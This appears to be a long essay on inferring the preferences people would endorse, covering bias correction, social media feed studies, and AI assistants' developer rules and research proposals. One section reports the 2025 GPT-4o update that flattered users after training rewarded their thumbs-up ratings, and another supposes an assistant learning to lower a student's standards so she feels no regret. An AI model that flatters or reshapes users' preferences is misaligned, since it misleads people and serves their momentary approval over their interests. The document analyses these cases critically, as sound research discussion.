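All these programs need someone to decide which influences on a choice are biases. An older proposal by Stuart Armstrong, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, would leave that decision to the person being modelled. The program infers preferences from the person's behaviour and corrects them for bias, but it counts an influence as a bias only if the person agrees to call it one. Someone might reject the effect of prejudice or worry on their decisions, or might want to be more consistent over time. The program would correct for the pull of television on Wednesday if Ana regards it as a bias, but not if she regards it as a reasonable wish to rest.

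Armstrong's proposal also allows intentional violations like Erna's with the last apple. In his example, a polite dinner guest takes the second-largest slice of cake, but would no longer want it if someone else took the largest first. If the guest endorses both independence of irrelevant alternatives as a general rule and this exception to it, the program should keep the exception.

For simplicity, Armstrong lets a person's views about their preferences overrule those preferences, but admits that this may be too strict. A wish to stop procrastinating is good, for example, but perhaps not if stopping would make the person less imaginative. The rule would also wrongly overrule Huck Finn's sympathy for Jim, which Huck would have called a bias.

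The proposal's main weakness is that the program's questions about what people endorse can shape their answers. Ana would probably say yes if asked whether she wants to stop wasting her evenings, which would make television a bias. But she might also say she wants to be able to relax without feeling guilty, if that were the question, and then the guilt would be the bias. Armstrong suggests using only behaviour from a period the program couldn't have influenced, such as the previous year. This prevents the program from affecting the record of what Ana did, but that record may contain little about which influences she would disown. If the program tries to fill the gap by estimating what she would have said if asked, it still has to choose the questions.

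More recent work suggests that badly worded questions are only part of the problem. *Beyond expert users* (2026) starts from evidence that shoppers have few settled preferences at first, and argues that an assistant's actions in a conversation determine which ones they form. Someone buying a chair can say at once how much they want to spend, but may have no view on how firm the seat should be until they try one, and may need an explanation before they care how the maker treated the wood. In a study with people, the right kind of prompt brought out preferences about features that users couldn't judge at first, and the features that needed a prompt varied from person to person. An assistant that asked nothing would avoid steering these users, but they would then have no preferences about those features for it to learn.

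## Evidence from social media feeds

Social media companies infer what people want mostly from what they click on, reply to and watch, and use those inferences to choose what to show next. Their feeds therefore rely on the rule that people want what they choose. Researchers can test how well this rule works by comparing a feed with what its users say they want, or with what they do when they aren't scrolling.

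Companies also earn more from advertising when people stay longer, which is an obvious reason a feed might serve its users badly. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) set that reason aside and ask what would happen if a company only wanted to make its users happy but could observe nothing except how long they stayed. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

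### Longer sessions and smaller benefits

Their model gives each person an impulsive system and a forward-looking one. Suppose Ana opens a video app. Each video is worth 2 units to her while she still wants to watch, and nothing once she has had enough. Spending the same time on something else would be worth 1 unit. After each video, there is an 80% chance that she still wants more. But each video also has a probability p of drawing her into the next one on impulse, whether or not she has had enough.

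On average Ana wants 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 videos, and she gains 1 unit from each. Impulse then keeps her watching for another p/(1 − p) videos on average, and she loses 1 unit on each of those. So

net benefit = 5 − p/(1 − p)

session length = 5 + p/(1 − p).

For any item value v, outside option W and chance q of still wanting more, the net benefit is (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p), and the session length is 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

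| Probability that impulse forces the next video | Videos per session | Net benefit to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0, because she stops opening the app |

If the company changes its mix of videos and p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, her sessions grow from 6 videos to 9, but her benefit falls from 4 to 1. If p instead stays at 0.5 and better videos raise her chance of wanting more from 80% to 87.5%, her sessions grow by the same amount, and her benefit rises from 4 to 7. The company can't tell which of these happened by looking only at the length of her sessions.

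If it keeps raising p, her sessions get longer until p passes 5/6, and then she quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting an account are often the heaviest users. They assume that Ana knows how strong the pull is. If she thinks p is 0.8 when it is really 0.9, she expects to gain 1 unit from each session but loses 4, and she may keep coming back.

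Videos that are harder to stop watching can still leave her better off, because they may also be more enjoyable. If videos with a p of 0.5 were worth 2.5 units each, her net benefit would be 6.5, which is more than she gets with no impulse. Even when impulse plays no part, a longer session doesn't always mean a greater benefit. A drawn-out series of instructional videos might be worth only 1.2 units per video and leave her wanting more 90% of the time. She would watch 10 videos instead of 5, but her net benefit would be 2 instead of 5.

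Kleinberg and colleagues prove that session length is a good guide when no content is very hard to stop watching and all of it is about equally valuable. To check whether these conditions hold, a company could survey people after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction first rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop watching.

The model treats the forward-looking system's preferences as Ana's actual ones, just as Shefrin and Thaler treated the planner's preferences as the person's own. It includes no argument for that choice, so it can't persuade someone who thinks Ana wanted an aimless evening of videos.

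### Limits that people set on their own phones

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured how much of their time on social media people would have ruled out beforehand. They recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The app let a randomly chosen group set a daily time limit for each of these, starting the next day. Setting a limit was optional, and participants earned nothing for doing it.

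Over 12 weeks, people who could set limits used these apps for 22 minutes a day less than people who could not, a 16% reduction. In the final weeks, 78% of those who could set limits still had limits low enough to restrict their use. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limit tool for three weeks.

People's use of these limits is stronger evidence of demand for commitment than the gym members' one-off decisions to sign a contract, because people lived with their limits for weeks and could change them. Those who used limits also tended to be people who said they wanted to cut down. With limits available, people reported that their screen time was closer to their ideal.

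In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers paid some people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. Three to six weeks after the payments ended, these people were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than others, so use seems to be partly a habit. Estimates of the total effect of poor self-control need to account for this, because an extra hour today also makes people want more tomorrow. Allcott and colleagues do so, and estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. Unlike the 22 minutes, which they measured, this estimate also depends on their model of how habits build up and fade.

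They define a self-control problem as using more than one would have chosen in advance, so they treat the advance choice as the real preference. Their app gave that choice an advantage. A new limit took effect only the next day, so someone halfway through a video usually couldn't override a limit they had set earlier.

Some versions of the app let people extend a limit at once, some made them wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some didn't let them extend it at all (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, *Digital addiction*, 2026). Some versions included a delay because temptation may fade quickly. A person who still wants another half-hour on Instagram after waiting 20 minutes has given better evidence that she endorses it than one who taps a button straight away. The researchers are still studying how much flexibility works best.

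The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched the amount of use they had called ideal. Allcott and colleagues contrast this with the limit tools built into most phones, which people rarely use, partly because they are buried in menus. The guidance may have helped people act on an existing wish to limit their use, or it may have given them the idea. About 42% of participants had said at the start that they didn't want to change how much they used their phones, so some of these people must have kept limits. Those who did may have been content with their total use but wanted to use one app less.

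The researchers estimate that the effect of self-control problems also varies widely, adding less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%. An observer who cut everyone's use by the average, 31%, would take away time that many of them would have chosen in advance.

### What people say about the posts they see

A time limit shows how much someone wants to see, but not which posts they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked people about individual posts in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, based on its predictions of what the person would reply to, share or linger on. The other was the ten most recent tweets from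 accounts the person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm's feed than with the most recent tweets. By that measure, they preferred the algorithm's feed. But when Milli and colleagues asked users to rate the tweets, they rated the algorithm's only 0.06 standard deviations higher, a very small difference. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets among the most recent ones. The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger, and its tweets overall left people feeling worse about the other political side.

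This study treats people's answers about each tweet as their real preferences. The answers are more considered than clicks, since people had to think about what they wanted to be shown. But people answered for about 20 tweets in a row, which is far from unhurried reflection. They may also have thought it more respectable to turn down an angry tweet than to admit enjoying it.

Milli and colleagues then built a hypothetical feed from these answers by picking the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It had less anger and less hostility between political sides than the algorithm's feed. But nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate and not only an impulse that algorithms exploit. If so, a feed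 that gave people what they endorse could still be one-sided.

Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of them. People might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. In another version of the feed, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. Nobody has used either feed, so the results don't show whether people would like them after a month.

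Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared people's feeds with their general values. In late 2024, 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) ranked values such as caring, tradition and security. A language model identified the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed. The researchers calculated how well each person's ranking matched those posts, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

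Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted when choosing among those posts conflicted slightly with their own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), whose figure was slightly positive in a repeat of the study.

Replies may explain part of this. The posts that people liked and shared fitted their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and those that Democrats replied to ran slightly against their values. People often reply to disagree. According to Epstein and colleagues, X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. X may therefore show someone who argues with a post more posts to argue with, and they may reply to those as well. The researchers haven't tested this explanation directly, and their engagement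 data covered only 961 likes, shares and replies by 149 people.

Values are also an imperfect guide to what a person wants to read. Someone who ranks caring first may still want to follow a crime story and may be glad to have argued about it. Following an account is a choice too, and the result for the accounts people follow suggests that an observer can learn more about people's values from a choice that shapes their future feed than from how they react to a post in front of them.

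### What twelve seconds of watching can mean

The philosopher Étienne Brown argues that this problem goes beyond any one company's choice of signals. In Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a person scrolls past one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. There are at least six possible explanations:

- They enjoy such videos and want more of them.
- The video caught their eye, but they would have been just as happy with the one they skipped.
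- It caught their eye, but they think such videos are a waste of time and would rather see ones like the video they skipped.
- They think both videos are a waste of time and would rather see something else entirely.
- They weren't watching, because their spouse had started talking to them.
- They hated it and watched anyway.

A system that records only the twelve seconds treats all six people alike and will probably show them all more of the same. Brown concludes that such systems can't track second-order desires, so they often feed desires that people would rather not have.

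The argument is strong against using watching time as evidence, but it doesn't rule out using other behaviour. The two women at the gym made identical ordinary choices, yet their responses to a contract offer could distinguish them. Similarly, someone who thinks these videos are a waste of time might set a limit or unfollow the account, while someone who enjoys them would not. These actions still need interpreting, as the gym contracts did, but they rule out some of the six explanations.

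Brown also assumes that second-order desires show who a person really is, which Huck Finn's conscience gives some reason to doubt.

### People who train their feeds

Some people know that a feed responds to what they do and choose accordingly. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who skip things they would enjoy so that the algorithm will offer them something better.

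One of his examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening longer. The music service earns more the longer she listens, so it would rather recommend the singer. In the model, her thoughtful side decides whether to accept a recommendation, and her impulsive side decides how long she then listens.

Suppose that during working hours each calm recommendation is worth 5 to her and each recommendation of the singer is worth 4. If she always accepts the singer, she gets 4 every time. If she refuses once, she gets nothing that time, but the service recommends calm music from then on. One refusal is enough to show what sort of listener she is because, in the model, people who really want the singer never refuse.

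Whether this is worth it depends on how much she cares about later recommendations. Let each one count γ times as much as the one before it. Refusing is better if

5γ/(1 − γ) > 4/(1 − γ),

which means that γ must be above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon of 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of recommendations she takes into account, and here it has to be more than 5. In general it has to be more than the value of the better item divided by the difference between the two values. If the singer were worth 4.9 to her, she would have to look 50 recommendations ahead, although she would also lose little by not bothering.

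If she doesn't plan far enough ahead, she accepts the singer every time, and the service never has a reason to change its recommendations. This case is hard because most other listeners want the singer. If enough of them shared her taste for calm music, the service would recommend it from the start.

A button that lets her show her lack of interest makes it easier for her to train the service, as long as pressing it is a small nuisance, because she no longer has to give up all of the singer's music to make her wishes known. Suppose pressing it lowers her payoff by 0.5, and the singer keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does. The service then gains by recommending the singer only if she accepts at least half the time, so she can press the button and still accept the singer a little less than half the time. While she is training the service, she gets about 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.5 on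 average instead of nothing, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5.

Shirali assumes that people know what each item is worth to them and discount the future at a steady rate, and that the algorithm knows how they are behaving. Present bias would make it harder to train a feed, because training means giving up something now for a later benefit. If the woman refuses the singer now instead of next time, she gives up 4 today to gain 5 at the next recommendation. With a β of 0.5, she values that gain at 2.5 at most, so if she is naive about her present bias, she will always plan to start training the service next time.

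In the evening, when she wants to relax, she would happily listen to the singer for hours. An observer who concluded from her refusals that she dislikes the singer would be wrong about her taste. The observer would still choose the right music for her while she works, but the wrong music for the evening.

### Asking for a different feed

Companies have begun to let people say what they want to see in their feeds. In February 2026, Meta introduced a tool on Threads, its text-based social network, that lets people ask to see more or less of something by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo" (Meta, *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, 2026). The request affects their feed for up to three days, according to Social Media Today. In June, Threads added a private version that lets people choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days (Ammon News, *Social media's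 next evolution*). Instagram has a similar tool that lists the topics Instagram has inferred a person likes. People can add or remove topics, according to EMARKETER's *Instagram's Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers*.

A temporary request suits a passing interest, such as a basketball game, better than a lasting wish. On Threads, what people do still affects their feeds for longer than what they request. Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* quotes an explanation that engaging with a lot of the requested posts should teach the main algorithm to keep showing them. If Ana asks for fewer celebrity videos and more about gardening, but watches only the remaining celebrity videos, her request will expire while her viewing will still affect her feed. Choosing topics also doesn't help much if she can't stop watching,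 whatever the topic.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people who use these new tools end up with feeds they endorse. The evidence on older controls is mixed. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people struggled to get the recommendations they said they wanted, even with controls available. Brown cites research finding that many people see no point in using controls, but notes that it covered simple buttons such as "see fewer posts like this", not tools that let people explain what they want. Some people may also not use controls because they need help setting them up, since most people in the experiment with phone limits set them once someone had walked them through it.

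Companies can also ask users about individual posts and use the answers to predict what other users would say. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts on seven major platforms agreed that many companies already do this, and that it can make people more likely to keep using a platform. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, continued use would be a good sign, because the forward-looking system decides whether to open the app. But the experiment that paid people to cut down suggests that they open apps partly out of habit, which would make continued use weaker evidence.

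More control could also prevent people from finding out what they want. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending stories and playlists about women who love women. She would probably never have asked for them. Brown suggests that a service could tell people which group its predictions place them in and ask whether they want more of what that group likes. It would also need to explain why it had placed them there. In another of Brown's examples, Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees posts aimed at conservative Muslim women and decides she must be behaving like one. She sees less of her family as a result, but the posts may have appeared only because of the neighbourhood she lives in.

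## AI assistants that aim at what users would endorse

Social media feeds learn mostly from what people watch. AI assistants also learn from what people say they like, such as when a user gives an answer a thumbs-up. A thumbs-up is a judgement, so it ought to be better evidence of what the user would endorse than time spent watching a video. But people usually give it right after reading the answer, before they have acted on it or found out whether it was right.

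### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and encouraged their impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such models. A model first learns to imitate good responses. It then writes responses to many prompts, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

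An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose Ana asks whether she can safely leave her report until Thursday. A frank answer scores 8 on the older signals and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 on the older signals and 9 on users' ratings.

| Weight on users' ratings | Score of the frank answer | Score of the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 | 5.8 |
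| 40% | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 7.0 |

Once the ratings make up more than about 43% of the score, training favours flattery, although the answers are the same as before.

In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the April changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. It had changed several things at once and didn't publish the effect of each, so the ratings probably contributed but may not have been the main cause.

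Momentary approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the users' reaction. It finished the release on a Friday, saw the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. The case is good evidence that quick approval can lead a model to behave in ways its developers didn't intend. It is weaker evidence about what users would have endorsed, because OpenAI didn't report how many would have rejected the flattering answers after thinking about them.

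OpenAI promised in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A few months later, it said in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* that it looks at whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. This covers a longer period than a thumbs-up does, but people can also come back out of habit, as they do with social media.

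### What the developers' rules ask for

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its model Claude, describes acceptable forms of reliance as "those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

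Suppose Leila, a student, asks Claude late at night for a finished essay. If she said earlier that she wants to become a better writer, the rule gives Claude a reason to offer an outline or comments on a draft instead. If she is a nurse taking a required course unrelated to her work, she might endorse relying on Claude, like the person who wanted code. If she has said nothing about her aims, Claude has to guess them from her being a student. Anthropic warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and asks Claude to check when a request is truly ambiguous.

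Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's decisions about their own lives. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should still try to fix it that way. Likewise, if Leila hears the concern about her writing and still wants the essay, respect for her autonomy is a reason to write it, though whether she would be cheating is a separate question.

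The rule on reliance therefore favours the Leila who set herself a goal over the one who is tired and has a deadline, but only when Claude has evidence of that goal. Without that evidence, Claude mostly does what she asks. Anthropic doesn't specify when the reflection should happen, and Leila might give different answers at the start of term, at midnight and after her exams.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company reorganised it around five values, including human agency, on 29 October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* quotes the passage closest to Anthropic's rule. OpenAI doesn't want a model to optimise for immediate approval or to decide privately what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret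 it, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. In Leila's case, the model could remind her that she had wanted to practise, then write the essay if she still asked for it.

In another Model Spec example, a user asks ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the model should ask one question and then place the order if the user confirms the exception. The user's current choice therefore overrides their earlier request after one reminder. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model shouldn't ask.

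Mowshowitz thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly, or at least make the earlier instruction hard to undo. Confirming an order takes seconds, so a person who wants cake will probably still want it when asked to confirm. A short wait, as in some versions of the phone-limit app, would be a stronger check. But the gym members lost money on their contracts, which is a reason not to let people lock themselves in too easily. A delay the user chose in advance would be a reasonable compromise for lava cake.

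OpenAI also has a rule against choosing between a user's selves without telling them. When a model compares job offers, it can use a priority the person mentioned before, such as predictable hours, but it must show that it has done so and let the person correct it (Infobae, *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores*, 2026). These documents state what the companies intend, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow them.

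### Helping people work out their values

Developers could try to collect people's reflective preferences directly. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that talks to people about their values before it predicts their judgements. In the first of two studies, 21 people at the University of Waterloo judged whether a computer character behaved respectfully while gathering apples in orchards owned by different characters.

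Each person went through these steps:

1. They looked at a varied set of examples and explained what was respectful or disrespectful in each.
2. A language model guessed which features had mattered to them and suggested others they might consider.
3. If this changed their mind, they could go through the examples again, and seven of the 21 did.
4. The system asked them about the example it was least sure of.

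A language model then used the whole conversation to predict how the person would label new examples. In the second study, nine people did the same for dilemmas in which a driverless car had to choose whom to harm. These are the shares of labels that each method predicted correctly, with the first column adjusted because one label was more common than the other:

| Method | Respectful behaviour | Driverless car |
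|---|---|---|
| Language model with the reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without it | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

In both studies, the model did better with the dialogue than without it, though the second study was very small. The dialogue helped most on respect, where people disagreed more about the right answer. For the driverless car, ordinary training on labels worked better than the dialogue, but it needed 30 labels from each person, while the dialogue used six examples.

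The comparison favours the dialogue more than it appears to, because people labelled the test examples after talking to the system. Its suggestions had led at least five people in the first study to revise what they meant by respect. A model given the conversation in which someone changed their mind will be better at predicting what they think afterwards. As with Armstrong's proposal, the system's questions may have produced the views it then learned. Blair and colleagues could have tested this by having a second system suggest different features and seeing whether people ended up with similar definitions, or by asking everyone again a week later.

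### Asking again after the advice has been used

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their conversations with AI assistants at two different times. Eight people used a browser extension for two weeks while they talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as usual. After a conversation about a topic such as travel, shopping or homework, the extension asked them to rate the conversation. If they later opened an email, such as a booking confirmation, that shared enough words with the conversation, the extension showed them the conversation again and asked for a new rating.

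The extension recorded 182 conversations, and people rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. When they changed their minds, they mostly became more critical. Trust ratings fell in 32 cases and rose in 8, accuracy ratings fell in 20 and rose in 3, and relevance ratings fell in 36 and rose in 18. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). The researchers tested five qualities, and five independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance more than a fifth of the time.

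The interviews suggest why some people changed their ratings. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another said the repeated questions had made her notice how readily the model agreed with her. The researchers could not always tell whether people had acted on the advice, because a matching email showed only that the topic had come up again.

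Delayed ratings seem most useful for catching errors of fact. The participant with the outdated policy had wanted the correct one all along, so her two ratings don't represent two selves with different values. Leila's essay is a harder case, because two days after handing it in she may be delighted, with the exam she needed the practice for still months away. Most of the conversations in the study were about homework, and 44 hours is probably too short to find out whether a student regrets getting so much help.

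### Judging by the final preferences

The obvious remedy is to wait longer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose judging a whole course of events by the preferences the person has at the end of it. In their model, every action an assistant takes can affect the world, the person's beliefs and the person's preferences. Let τ stand for everything that happens up to time T, and θ_T for the person's preferences at that time. The assistant may follow a plan only if

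D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where D measures how much the person would, looking back, prefer some readily available change to what happened, and ε is the amount of regret the designers will tolerate.

The difficulty is that the assistant helps to produce θ_T. Suppose one assistant writes all of Leila's essays for a year. She comes to think that writing is a waste of time and ends the year with no regrets, so D is 0. Another assistant teaches her to write. She becomes good at it but wishes she had spent more evenings with her friends, so D is 1. If ε is 0.5, only the first assistant passes. A system trained to meet this condition could learn to lower people's standards, much as GPT-4o learned to please them.

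Kanwal and Tran anticipate this and add a limit on influence. They compare the preferences a person is expected to have with those they would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention by the assistant. The gap must never exceed a maximum, and its total over time must stay within a budget. Suppose Leila's wish to write her own essays would have stayed at 7 out of 10, but the first assistant lowers it by half a point a week. If the maximum gap is 1, the assistant breaks the limit in the third week, when the gap reaches 1.5.

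An inspiring teacher who raised her wish to write from 7 to 9 would break it too. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline. The teacher would then pass, but only because the designers had already decided that a tutor's influence is the right kind. Kanwal and Tran accept that such choices are value judgements. They also accept that comparing people with how they would have turned out if left alone is inadequate when they were already heading for addiction or violence.

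Their other conditions help with some forms of manipulation. One is that an assistant must not increase a person's factual errors, so it couldn't persuade Leila that employers never read anything. But it might make writing seem pointless by making it unnecessary, without telling her anything false. Another is that an assistant should keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. This is probably the best protection for Leila, because she can stop writing after she has learned how, but can't learn the night before an exam.

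Kanwal and Tran haven't tested their proposal, which is a theoretical sketch. Nobody can observe what Leila would have wanted without the assistant, though researchers could estimate the average effect by giving different assistants to randomly chosen groups of students. The choice of T also matters, because Leila might be grateful at graduation and sorry ten years later.

A stricter rule would not rely on the person's preferences at any one moment. Micah Carroll and colleagues, whose model Kanwal and Tran extend, considered allowing an assistant to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always passes that test, and Kanwal and Tran expect that an assistant following the rule would often do nothing. Like the standard that lets any of a person's selves object, the rule is safe mainly because it forbids so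 many actions.

### Standards for the assistant's role

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that an AI system should aim to meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than target preferences. They argue that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them.

In Leila's case, this could make the answer much simpler. A tutor doesn't hand over finished essays, so a tutoring program wouldn't either, regardless of what she asked for at midnight or how she felt about it at graduation. A program that drafts a company's letters would write them. Nobody would have to work out which Leila is the real one. Her teacher and classmates would also have a say, which they don't get under a rule about what she would endorse, since she might approve of cheating even after long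 and careful thought.

But people use the same assistant as a tutor, a secretary and a confidant, sometimes in one evening, so someone has to decide which role applies. If Leila doesn't say whether she wants a tutor or a ghostwriter, the assistant still has to guess what she would endorse. Even within one role, good tutors disagree about how hard to push a student who wants to stop, and they would probably consider whether she will later be glad they pushed her.

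A community's standards can also be wrong. Huck Finn's town expected a boy who met a man escaping from slavery to turn him in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' requirement that everyone with a stake should agree would have ruled this out, because Jim, the escaping man, would have had a say. Today's assistants don't meet this demanding requirement. Anthropic and OpenAI write their own rules, although Anthropic had outside help and OpenAI said after the GPT-4o update that it was exploring ways to include broader, democratic feedback.
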